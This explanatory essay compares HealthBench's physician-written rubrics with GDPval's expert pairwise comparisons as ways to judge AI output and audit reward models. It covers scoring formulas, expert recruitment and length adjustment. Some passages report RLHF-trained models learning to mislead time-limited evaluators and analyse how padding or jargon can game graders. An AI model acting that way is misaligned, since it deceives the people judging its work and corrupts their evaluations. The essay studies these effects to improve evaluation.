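# HealthBench and GDPval: expert-written rubrics and expert comparisons as ways to judge AI output

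## Two ways to use an expert's judgment

HealthBench and GDPval are benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) that OpenAI published in 2025. Both measure how well a language model does work that normally requires professional training, and both rely on experts to say what good work is, but at different stages. Physicians wrote HealthBench's scoring criteria in advance, and a language model applies them to each answer. For GDPval, professionals compare a model's finished work with a human professional's, both unlabeled, and say which is better. The choice between these methods matters in practice to anyone who must check a reward model.

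A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs. Developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. For example, a reward model might score two draft replies to a patient's question 1.8 and 0.8, and training would then make replies like the first more likely. Developers build reward models because people are too slow and expensive to rate every output in a training run.

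The human judgments usually come as choices between two responses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(r(Q,R_1) - r(Q,R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The two drafts above differ in score by 1.0, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts $r$ until the probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The formula has no term for truth, so if labellers tend to pick answers that sound right, training raises the scores of answers that sound right.

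Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this problem over a whole training run (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model). Their reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two models' replies. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After training, their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model was small even for 2024 and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems,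 but the mechanism doesn't depend on either condition.

Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated some of the features that reward models pick up. They rewrote answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. For example, a plain remark that exercise helps blood pressure and weight became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. Across five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and for vagueness. The labels in the training data leaned the same way as the reward models, but only slightly for jargon. When only one response had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time.

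*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, suggests that labels from experts would have been somewhat different. It reanalyses a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged the same pairs of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Counting cases where only one group called a tie, their labels differed on 23.6%. Jha treats 9.2% as a floor because dropping the pairs that split either group leaves the easier ones. Jha also conjectures that reward models inherit the difference, but did not train one to test this. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), lay users' criteria stressed clarity, format and tone, with less emphasis on technical correctness, which is a plausible source of the difference.

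So someone has to audit the reward model, which means testing its scores against expert judgments that were not used to train it. For example, cardiologists might choose the better of two replies to each of 200 patient questions, and the auditor would count how often the reward model had scored the cardiologists' choice higher.

### Rubrics and comparisons

An auditor can collect expert judgments with a rubric, a list of criteria and point values that someone writes for one task before anyone grades the response. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, documentation for a version of the benchmark that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives an example. In it, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin and that she is scared of needles. Four of the rubric's six criteria add points, and two subtract them.

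Each line is a criterion, which a grader judges met or not met. "Addresses needle phobia concerns" is worth 6 points, for example, and fabricating clinical information costs 8. (The example is best read as an illustration. It carries the theme tag "diabetes", which is missing from the documentation's own list of HealthBench themes.)

In a pairwise comparison, an expert judges which of two outputs for the same task is better, or that they tie, without needing a list of criteria. For example, an accountant might open two spreadsheets made for the same request and pick one.

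In either method, a language model can take the expert's place as an automated grader, applying a rubric or picking the better output. In the insulin example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, marks the needle criterion as met because the reply mentions fine needles and injection technique.

### The two benchmarks

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 13 May 2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The user is a member of the public in some conversations and a clinician in others. The conversations run over several turns and in many languages, and they cover situations such as emergencies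 and questions on which the medical evidence is uncertain. The model under test writes a reply, and an automated grader checks it against the criteria for that conversation. OpenAI's announcement, as Fierce Healthcare reported it, describes the conversations as simulated, produced by synthetic generation and by people trying to make models fail. Inspect Evals calls them "real conversations", but the announcement is the better authority on where the data came from.

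*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) followed in September 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a deliverable, meaning a finished product such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. A deliverable takes a professional about seven hours on average to make. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, called the gold subset, and had experts in the relevant occupation grade the deliverables for them. The experts ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and wrote out their reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the result as a win, tie or loss for the model against the human expert's work.

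### Before or after seeing the response

HealthBench's experts decided what counts before seeing the response to be graded, while GDPval's experts decide by comparing two finished products. HealthBench also includes some judgments that physicians made after reading a response. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 cases in which a physician marked a criterion met or not met. But the physicians were applying 34 existing criteria and could not add a point that the response had brought to mind.

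Some evidence suggests that people need to add such points. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for writing and testing grading criteria. The practitioners kept refining their criteria as they graded, and even changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs. The study covered only nine people and one tool, which is weak support for such a general claim.

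A stronger case comes from materials science. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026), ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of crystals from diagrams of their electrons' energies. They looked for flat bands, where the energy hardly changes with the electrons' momentum. A formula written in advance also scored flatness. The experts' majority verdict matched the formula's result on 83% of the pairs where neither was a tie.

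The remaining 17% could have been carelessness. If two experts depart from the formula independently, at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, they should disagree with each other at the rate

$$e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$$

which comes to 32% when both rates are 20%. The observed disagreement was lower than this for 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts. Experts could also depart from the formula together just because some comparisons are hard for everyone, so Okabe and colleagues checked the result with difficulty taken into account, and it held. They conclude that the experts share a criterion "they can apply but cannot write down". Part of it can be written down after the fact, as it happens. The formula demanded a band that stays near a given energy over at least half of the path sampled, while the experts also valued shorter flat stretches. Still, this was a single numerical formula, and a physician's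 rubric with a line for each concern has more room to capture what its author knows.

Choosing criteria after seeing the outputs also has drawbacks. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* reports that both domain experts and lay users changed their criteria during review, and raises the possibility that they were partly fitting their criteria to the outputs they saw. An expert who has just read two mediocre reports may forget to ask for something missing from both, and a rubric written beforehand protects against that.

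A rubric also records why a response scored as it did. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, objects that a bare preference only ranks answers against each other, so it gives no reasons tied to criteria and no grade that holds when the set of answers changes. GDPval's graders justify their choices in writing, which addresses the lack of reasons. But its grades still depend on the comparison, since a response that beat one professional's spreadsheet might have lost to a better one.

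### Why their results cannot settle the question

OpenAI built both benchmarks to measure AI models, not to audit reward models. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a way to see what AI can do in the economy before this is visible in adoption figures. Karan Singhal, who runs OpenAI's health AI team, said HealthBench was for AI researchers and for healthcare organisations that want evidence about uses and limitations. Both projects checked an automated grader against their experts, which is the closest either comes to an audit. But HealthBench's grader is a general-purpose model with instructions, and GDPval's is one trained for grading. Their agreement with experts is little evidence about a reward model that learned from other people's labels.

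The benchmarks also differ in much more than the method of grading.

| | HealthBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Health | 44 occupations in nine sectors, healthcare among them |
| Output under judgment | A reply in a conversation | Finished files, such as spreadsheets and slide decks |
| Standard | The criteria for that conversation | A human professional's deliverable |
| Each judgment | Met or not met | Win, tie or loss |
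| Grader for the main results | Automated grader | Professionals in the occupation |

Suppose a reward model agreed with physicians on 75% of HealthBench's criteria and with professionals on 65% of GDPval's comparisons. This would not show that rubrics are the easier test, because the difference could not be attributed to grading alone. The reward model might be more accurate on medicine than on real estate, or on prose than on spreadsheets. A guess is also more likely to be right on HealthBench, which has two possible answers, than on GDPval, which has three. Using only GDPval's healthcare tasks would not help much. There are at most 25 public ones, since each sector has at most five occupations with five public tasks each, and they still require deliverables, while HealthBench requires replies.

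*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences in law, keeping the tasks and the pool of experts the same and changing only the grading method. A language model wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality, and practising attorneys gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The preferences put the levels in the intended order far more reliably and took less than half the time. Their average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908, against 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The gap was much narrower on a measure computed judgment by judgment, 0.669 against 0.542, so a good part of the advantage appears only when many comparisons are pooled.

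Yang and colleagues call theirs the first public dataset from a high-expertise field to pair both kinds of judgment in this way, but *ResearchQA* (2025) had already collected both from experts on answers to research questions. The legal result is good evidence that the grading method can change the verdict even within the same subject. It is less clear how far this extends to medicine, because the "right" order came from prompts that asked for better or worse work, and a dangerous medical answer may differ from a safe one by a single sentence.

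## Who the experts were and what they produced

HealthBench and GDPval drew on separate groups of experts. HealthBench's experts are physicians who have worked in many countries, and GDPval's are professionals who each have years of experience in one occupation.

### HealthBench's physicians

Published accounts differ on how the 262 physicians are connected to "60 countries". Fierce Healthcare reports that they have practised in 60 countries at some time, HTN describes them as practising across 60 countries, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes them as "from 60 countries". Fierce Healthcare's wording is the safest because it is the weakest claim. By that wording, a doctor who trained in Lagos and now works in London counts for two countries. Even if each doctor counted for only one, 203 of them could work in a single country,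 with one in each of the other 59.

The Decoder also says the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 26 specialties as HealthBench's categories for physicians, so that number probably describes the doctors as well. They had a language model sort 3,667 of the conversations into these specialties, and family, internal and emergency medicine accounted for 53%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, notes that HealthBench does not report how many conversations are in each language, so some languages might have only a handful.

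Neither The Decoder nor Inspect Evals explains how OpenAI chose the physicians, and neither mentions a minimum number of years in practice, an entry test or an acceptance rate. The published grading data don't explain the selection either. They cover 186 of the 262 physicians under anonymous IDs, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases they graded.

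*ClinConsensus* adds that a language model generated most of the HealthBench conversations, that some prompts were based on searches, and that OpenAI filtered the conversations for quality. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, describes them as mostly patient-facing.

The physicians mainly contributed the criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. If OpenAI had divided the work evenly, each physician would have covered 19 conversations and written about 185 criteria.

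OpenAI kept a small set of 34 "consensus criteria" after an extra check in which a majority of several physicians found them appropriate to a conversation. They cover behaviours such as referring emergencies and asking for missing information, and apply to 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. The other criteria belong to rubrics that physicians tailored to individual conversations.

### GDPval's professionals

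Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval's recruitment in much more detail, especially in a later version of their paper. OpenAI found applicants through direct outreach and platforms such as LinkedIn. Applicants needed fluent English, at least four years of full-time work in the occupation, and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The accepted experts had 14 years of experience on average.

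The paper gives the share of applicants accepted as "less than 10%" in one place and about 10% in another. The later version attributes the rejections to insufficient experience, so the low rate mostly shows that many people applied without the required background. It is weak evidence that the interview or the quiz was hard to pass.

GDPval had at least five experts for each occupation. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, so if there were only five experts, each would have written six tasks, and one accountant's view of the job would shape a fifth of the accounting tasks. Across all 44 occupations, the minimum comes to 220 experts, fewer than the 262 HealthBench had for medicine alone.

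### From a draft to a graded task

A new writer began with a practice task and could contribute real ones only after an experienced reviewer had approved it. Every later submission went through the same process. An OpenAI model first screened the task for problems such as missing files or work that would take only five minutes. The writer could ignore its suggestions.

Human review then has three stages:

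1. A generalist checks that the task meets the project's requirements.
2. Another broker checks that it is typical of the occupation, and that a colleague could complete it with the files provided.
3. A third reviewer sends comments, and the writer revises until the task meets the standard.

A task could go through more than one round. Tasks received five human reviews on average and at least three.

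Most of the reviewers had started as task writers. OpenAI's researchers read all the early submissions, picked the people whose work was consistently good, and trained them to review. The best of these became lead reviewers and helped find more reviewers. This kept the standard consistent, but it also spread the researchers' view of a good task through the whole pool, so five reviews from people selected this way are not fully independent.

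OpenAI recruited additional experts to grade the deliverables, and screened graders with a questionnaire about their occupation. Using a separate group is important because the expert who produced the human deliverable would recognise it even with the labels hidden.

Experts rated the gold subset's tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represented real work. Graders considered 89% of them well specified. These ratings apply to individual tasks and do not show that the tasks together cover an occupation. GDPval leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, communication with other people or a lot of tacit knowledge, and such work is a large part of many jobs. By Patwardhan and colleagues' count, the gold subset touches 208 of 1,470 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

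GDPval's experts wrote rubrics too, and a second expert from the task's occupation reviewed them. These rubrics guide an automated grader and are not used in the main results.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests work for clinicians: consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians supplied the conversations this time, as well as the rubrics. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary of OpenAI's paper, gives 190 physicians across 50 countries and 28 specialties. Some of them were using ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's chatbot for medical professionals, in their ordinary clinical and academic work. About a third of the final examples come from red-teaming, in which physicians deliberately tried to make a model fail. (The summary's counts for the three kinds of work add up to 476, while the benchmark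 has 525 examples, so it either leaves out a category or contains an error.)

Each example passed through three phases. One physician created the conversation, wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. Another independently reviewed the example for realism, difficulty and rubric quality. A final adjudication settled ambiguities and confirmed clinical accuracy. At least three physicians helped judge every example, so this check covered whole rubrics. In the original HealthBench, only the 34 consensus criteria are known to have had this kind of check.

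According to OpenMFM, physicians in the first phase rated difficulty against OpenAI's leading models, so each physician had probably read a model's reply while preparing an example. A physician who has seen a reply miss a drug interaction can add a criterion for it. Adding criteria this way would capture some of what the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study noticed only once they started grading, although a later model may still make a mistake that no physician has seen.

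OpenAI selected the 525 examples from 15,079 candidates, and difficult ones appear about 3.5 times as often as they would in a plain sample. If 10% of the candidates were difficult, about 35% of the benchmark would be. Now suppose that a reward model misjudges 40% of difficult cases and 10% of the others. Its error rate would be

$$0.35 \times 40\% + 0.65 \times 10\% = 20.5\%$$

on the benchmark, but only 13% on the candidates as a whole. An auditor who used these examples would learn more about hard cases from each hour of a physician's time, but would have to reweight the result before calling it an everyday error rate.

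OpenAI used its own models to define difficulty, so the selection also favours cases that those models handled poorly. Another company's model may have different weaknesses, and the benchmark could miss them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* raises a related concern, that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

OpenAI also had physicians in the relevant specialty write their own answers, with no time limit and no AI assistance. These answers resemble GDPval's human deliverables, but each is scored separately with a rubric instead of being compared directly with the model's answer.

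### Should clinical guidelines replace expert opinion?

Extra reviewers can catch one reviewer's mistakes, but not a habit they all share. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) make this kind of objection to HealthBench in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, arguing that it relies on expert opinion where it should rely on high-quality clinical evidence, and so risks building regional biases and individual doctors' quirks into the scores. They expect the most harm in low- and middle-income countries, because the benchmark covers neglected tropical diseases sparsely and doesn't always match local guidelines. For example, a child with a fever in western Kenya may need a malaria test, and a physician who has only worked in Norway might not think to put that in a rubric.

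Mutisya and colleagues propose linking rubrics to clinical practice guidelines, recording which version of the guideline applies, and weighting scores by the strength of the evidence. They would set the weights using GRADE, a common system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, so a criterion based on several large trials would count for more than one based on custom. Further rules would override the guideline where the context calls for it. They also want to use guidelines to determine the rewards a model receives during training.

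How far does recruiting from 60 countries answer them? Suppose that physician $i$, working in region $r$, writes criteria that depart from the best evidence by

$$d_i = h + b_r + e_i$$

where $h$ is a habit that physicians share everywhere, $b_r$ is a habit of the region and $e_i$ is a personal quirk. Averaging over 262 physicians makes the quirks mostly cancel. The regional habits cancel only if they pull in different directions and no region dominates, which the number of countries alone cannot establish. The shared habit $h$ doesn't cancel at all, however many physicians take part. And an auditor who looks at a reward model's verdict on a single reply gets no benefit from averaging, because that reply's rubric still carries its author's quirks.

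Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in met/not-met labels, while the criterion's identity explained 15.8%. So physicians differ little in how strict they are overall, but the 2.4% would not reflect a physician being strict only about certain kinds of cases. The labels also come from applying the consensus criteria, and a physician's quirks can have more influence when writing a rubric from scratch. The analysis compares physicians and specialties but not countries, so regional bias remains untested.

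HealthBench's largest theme, according to Inspect Evals, is global health, with 1,097 conversations about adapting to different healthcare settings and levels of resources. But the rubric for a conversation about a poorly equipped clinic may still omit the local guideline, and *ClinConsensus* reports that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China. Recruiting physicians widely also does not ensure that a largely machine-generated set of conversations includes the right diseases.

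Guidelines could settle only some of the criteria, though. In Inspect Evals' breakdown, 33% of criteria concern accuracy, 39% completeness, and the remaining 28% communication, awareness of context and following instructions. No clinical trial determines how to respond to a patient's fear of needles, for example. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative (roughly, about what a good reply ought to do), and the majority vote was normative for 70%. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain, but it seems clear that much of what physicians judged isn't covered by the evidence that GRADE rates.

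The objection is therefore most convincing for criteria about diagnosis and treatment. A link to a dated guideline would let an auditor check such a criterion without asking another physician and see when the criterion had gone out of date. The objection is less convincing as a case for replacing physicians' judgment in general, because guidelines also come from panels of experts, they differ between countries, and a fifth of HealthBench's conversations involve ambiguous symptoms or changing medical knowledge.

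GDPval's judgments are more likely than HealthBench's to reflect regional habits. Its experts were mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and all worked in English. Patwardhan and colleagues report no demographic information beyond region and work experience. A grader used to American accounting conventions might mark down a report that correctly follows international ones. The American convention is right for an employer in Ohio, but preferring it becomes a bias when someone uses the same judgments to audit a reward model for users in Nairobi or Jakarta.

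The part of the objection about evidence is weaker for GDPval, because most occupations have no equivalent of GRADE. There is no body of trials on how to lay out a sales presentation, so the opinion of experienced professionals is the best standard available. The exceptions are tasks that can be checked against outside rules, such as accounting standards, statutes and, for nurses, the kind of clinical guidelines that Mutisya and colleagues recommend.

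Bias would also be harder to find in GDPval than in HealthBench, where a critic can dispute a specific line in a rubric. A GDPval grader's written reasons may not mention the habit behind a preference. The task's writer and the grader share an occupation and probably come from the same few countries. If both prefer a certain format for legal memos, the human-written memo gains an advantage that neither would notice.

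### Many authors or a matched professional

HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria that anyone can apply to a new reply without consulting them again. This means the physicians will not be there to amend a criterion when a reply raises something unexpected. A wide range of experience among them makes it more likely that one of them has already thought of it.

GDPval recruits judges who do the same job as the person who made the deliverable. An accountant, for example, may notice that a spreadsheet's total is typed in when it should be a formula. But the judgment covers only the deliverables that accountant reviewed, so an expert has to judge the next model's spreadsheet separately.

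There is little evidence from medicine that matching experts to the work improves their judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that grading within their own specialty changed how often physicians disagreed. However, the specialties in their data were guesses, and they warn that they could have missed a real effect. Disagreement is also an imperfect test of expertise, since a cardiologist who spots an error that two family doctors overlook will disagree with both of them.

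## How HealthBench turns criteria into a score, and what that score rewards

After a model replies to the last message in a HealthBench conversation, an automated grader checks the reply against each rubric criterion separately and returns "met" or "not met". OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the grader, according to HTN. Inspect Evals reports that grading one reply can take 10 to 20 calls to the grader. The grader never rates the reply as a whole. Its verdicts can be wrong, and physicians sometimes disagree about them too, but the score is calculated as if each verdict were correct.

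### From verdicts to a score

A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply that meets it gets all of its points, with no partial credit. Negative criteria describe faults, so "met" is bad news there. The score for one reply is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The denominator counts only the positive points, so a reply that covers everything and commits no listed fault scores 1.

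In an invented case, a man writes that his 70-year-old father has had pressure in his chest for half an hour, and asks which painkiller to give him. The first reply plainly tells him to call an ambulance, but adds that the pain is probably a strained muscle. The second reply is identical except for an extra sentence telling him to have his father sit down and rest until help comes.

| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
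|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Met | Met |
| Explains what to do while waiting | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Suggests that the pain is probably harmless | −8 | Met | Met |
| Total | | 5 | 10 |
| Score | | 5/18 = 0.28 | 10/18 = 0.56 |

The extra sentence doubles the score, although the dangerous remark about a strained muscle is still there. Deleting that remark from the first reply instead would have raised the score more, to 13/18, or 0.72. So the formula rewards fixing the fault more, but it also lets a reply make up for a fault with unrelated good advice. A physician who thought the remark might stop the son from calling an ambulance would probably fail the reply with or without the extra sentence.

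A reply that only offered the false reassurance would score −8/18, or −0.44. Inspect Evals keeps negative scores for single replies, averages over all the conversations, and only then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If one reply scores 1 and another −0.44, their average is 0.28, but setting the negative score to zero first would give 0.50. Keeping negative scores means that a harmful reply lowers a model's average more than an empty one does. The unclipped scores are more useful to an auditor, who cares more about single replies than about the average.

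Every conversation has the same weight in the average, so a point affects the average more when the rubric has fewer positive points in total. The 5-point criterion above changes the reply's score by 0.28, but it would change it by only 0.05 in a rubric with 100 positive points.

Inspect Evals estimates the uncertainty of the average score with a bootstrap. It draws 1,000 new samples from the original conversations, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies between them. In its runs on 250 conversations, the standard error was about 0.019, which implies that scores for single replies have a standard deviation of about 0.30. On all 5,000 conversations, the standard error would then be about 0.004. This covers only the chance variation in which conversations are in the benchmark, and not gaps in the rubrics, because a rubric that leaves out something important does so in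 every sample.

### Axes, themes and subsets

HealthBench labels each criterion with an axis, the quality it tests, and each conversation with a theme, the situation it presents. Of the five axes, completeness and accuracy together account for 72% of the criteria. Context awareness, which includes asking for missing information, accounts for 16%, communication quality for 8% and following instructions for 4%. The score for an axis uses the same formula with only that axis's criteria. A model can therefore do well on accuracy and badly on context awareness in the same set of replies.

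The theme counts in Inspect Evals add up to exactly 5,000, so each conversation has one theme.

| Theme | What it tests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapting to local resources and care settings | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handling ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence | 1,071 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Matching the user's level of knowledge | 919 |
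| Context seeking | Noticing what is missing and asking for it | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognising emergencies and directing people to care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Clinical documentation and similar work | 477 |
| Response depth | Giving the amount of detail the task needs | 360 |

An overlong reply can gain on many more criteria than it can lose on, because there are about five criteria on completeness for every one on communication quality, where HTN lists response length and level of detail. This ratio counts criteria, not points, so a few heavy penalties for rambling could partly offset this advantage. Response depth, the theme in which an overlong reply should do worst, is also the smallest of the seven.

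HealthBench Hard, one of two subsets OpenAI released with the full benchmark, consists of 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 0.32 on it, against 0.60 on the full set. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 on HealthBench Hard. Penalties in some conversations cancel points earned in others, so a model can score close to zero even when its replies meet some of the criteria.

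HealthBench Consensus grades replies only on the 34 consensus criteria, and current models meet nearly all of them. The subset is more useful for finding failures than for ranking models, and published results often report an error rate instead of a score.

An average also hides the occasional terrible reply. To address this, OpenAI added a stress test which, according to The Decoder, measures how good a model's least helpful response is. Good answers to other people don't help a patient who gets a bad one, so this measure is arguably closer to what a clinic would want to know than the headline score.

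### Coverage pays, and only listed faults cost

A model deciding whether to add a sentence faces a simple calculation. Let $q_+$ be the chance that the sentence meets a new criterion worth $w_+$ points, and $q_-$ the chance that it commits a listed fault worth $-w_-$. The sentence raises the expected score whenever

$$q_+\,w_+ > q_-\,w_-$$

A sentence with a 20% chance of earning 5 points and a 5% chance of losing 8 has an expected gain of 0.6 points. Adding a sentence carries no penalty in itself, so one that might earn points and can't lose any is always worth adding. A developer who trained a model on such scores should expect replies that mention every consideration a physician might have listed.

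A fault, by contrast, lowers the score only if someone thought of it in advance. If the second reply to the man with the ill father also suggested giving the father a double dose of his blood-pressure tablets, a physician reading it would notice the potentially dangerous advice at once. The score would still be 0.56, because the rubric has no line about it.

Broad criteria partly fill this gap. The rubric in Inspect Evals' example takes off 8 points for any fabricated clinical information, but it takes off the same amount for one invented fact as for five. The deduction also wouldn't apply to the advice about the tablets, since the drug is real and only the advice is wrong. A criterion like "contains anything unsafe" would cover that advice, but the grader would have to judge what is unsafe, and physicians write specific criteria in large part to spare the grader that judgment.

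Partial credit is also a design choice. *InclusionMed* (2026), which tests AI models on a range of healthcare tasks, includes a benchmark with 670 checkpoints that counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint in that case. Under that rule, both replies to the chest-pain question would fail, and adding a sentence about resting would not change the result. The drawback is that a nearly perfect reply and a useless one get the same result. All-or-nothing scoring seems better suited to work where one mistake spoils the product than to advice, where most replies will leave something out.

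### Length

Length is the best-documented way for a reply to gain points without getting better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that HealthBench and HealthBench Professional can reward longer responses. According to the card, longer answers may contain more valuable content, but they also have more chances to satisfy positive criteria, and developers can use length to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts its scores for length.

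On a scale from 0 to 100, the adjustment is

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S_{\text{raw}} - k\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $L$ is the length of the final response in characters and $k$ depends on the benchmark. The rate is steepest on Hard, where $k$ is 3.92, and almost flat on Consensus, where it is 0.20. The full HealthBench has a $k$ of 2.99, about twice the 1.47 that OpenAI uses for HealthBench Professional. A response of 2,000 characters, or somewhat over 300 words, keeps its score. A 4,000-character answer on HealthBench Professional loses

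$$1.47 \times \frac{4000-2000}{500} = 5.88$$

points, so a raw score of 65 becomes 59.12. The same length would cost 11.96 points on HealthBench and 15.68 on Hard, but only 0.80 on Consensus. Shorter answers gain at the same rate, so a 1,000-character answer on HealthBench Professional gets 2.94 points added.

The card gives raw scores, adjusted scores and mean lengths for five OpenAI models. Putting the mean lengths into the formula reproduces all twenty adjusted scores to within about 0.1 points, including those that went up because the answers were short.

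| Model | Professional: raw | Adjusted | HealthBench: raw | Adjusted | Hard: raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 33.8 | 31.5 |

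On HealthBench, the adjustment moves Astra, whose answers average 1,760 characters, from third place to first. Terra has the highest raw score and GPT-5.5 the second highest, with answers averaging about 2,300 characters. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.5 falls from third to last. The order stays the same on HealthBench Professional because all five models write answers of over 3,000 characters there and the gaps between them are larger.

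So ranking these models by raw HealthBench scores would partly rank them by how much they write. Reward models can also overvalue long answers. If an auditor checks such a reward model against raw rubric scores, some of the agreement will come from this shared bias.

The adjustment makes padding less profitable but doesn't remove the incentive. Take a rubric with 60 positive points, where covering one more 5-point criterion adds 8.3 points to the score. Another 500 characters cost 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, so writing them pays off if they have more than an 18% chance of covering the criterion. On HealthBench the threshold is 36%. A model that knows roughly what physicians tend to list could beat either figure with a well-chosen paragraph. (The models don't see the details of the penalty in their prompts, according to OpenAI, so they can't tune their answers to it during the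 test itself.)

The rule also applies regardless of what the user asked for. A clinician who requests a full discharge summary may need 4,000 characters, and the model loses 5.88 points for supplying them. A blank reply that met no criteria would receive 15.68 points on Hard if the formula applies down to zero characters. Training a model on the adjusted score might well push it towards very short answers on questions where it was likely to score low anyway.

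Adjusting for length is still better than ignoring it when comparing models whose answers differ by a few hundred characters. *InclusionMed* also reports the adjusted score because length can influence automated grading. The adjustment works less well for judging a single answer, where a reader can check whether the extra text was useful.

### Current scores

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress among the best models. It thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point where differences between models' scores reflect inconsistent criteria and grading more than differences in quality. The published results fit this view, as the five models' adjusted scores span 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.5 on HealthBench and 0.5 on Consensus, where all of them score between 95.1 and 95.6. OpenAI also says that gains on HealthBench Professional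 have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better, but it hasn't shown the data in the card.

One possible reason for the ceiling near 58 out of 100 is that many rubrics contain points a good answer could reasonably leave out, so no answer of sensible length would cover them all. Another is that newer models write more concisely. o3 scored 60 at launch, higher than any of the five raw scores in the table. If o3 wrote longer answers, a change in style would partly explain the apparent lack of progress since 2025.

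If single replies vary as much on HealthBench Professional as in Inspect Evals' runs of HealthBench, a score based on 525 examples has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Astra's 4.2-point lead over Sol is therefore probably real, particularly because both models answered the same questions. A one-point lead would be only weak evidence of a real difference between two models.

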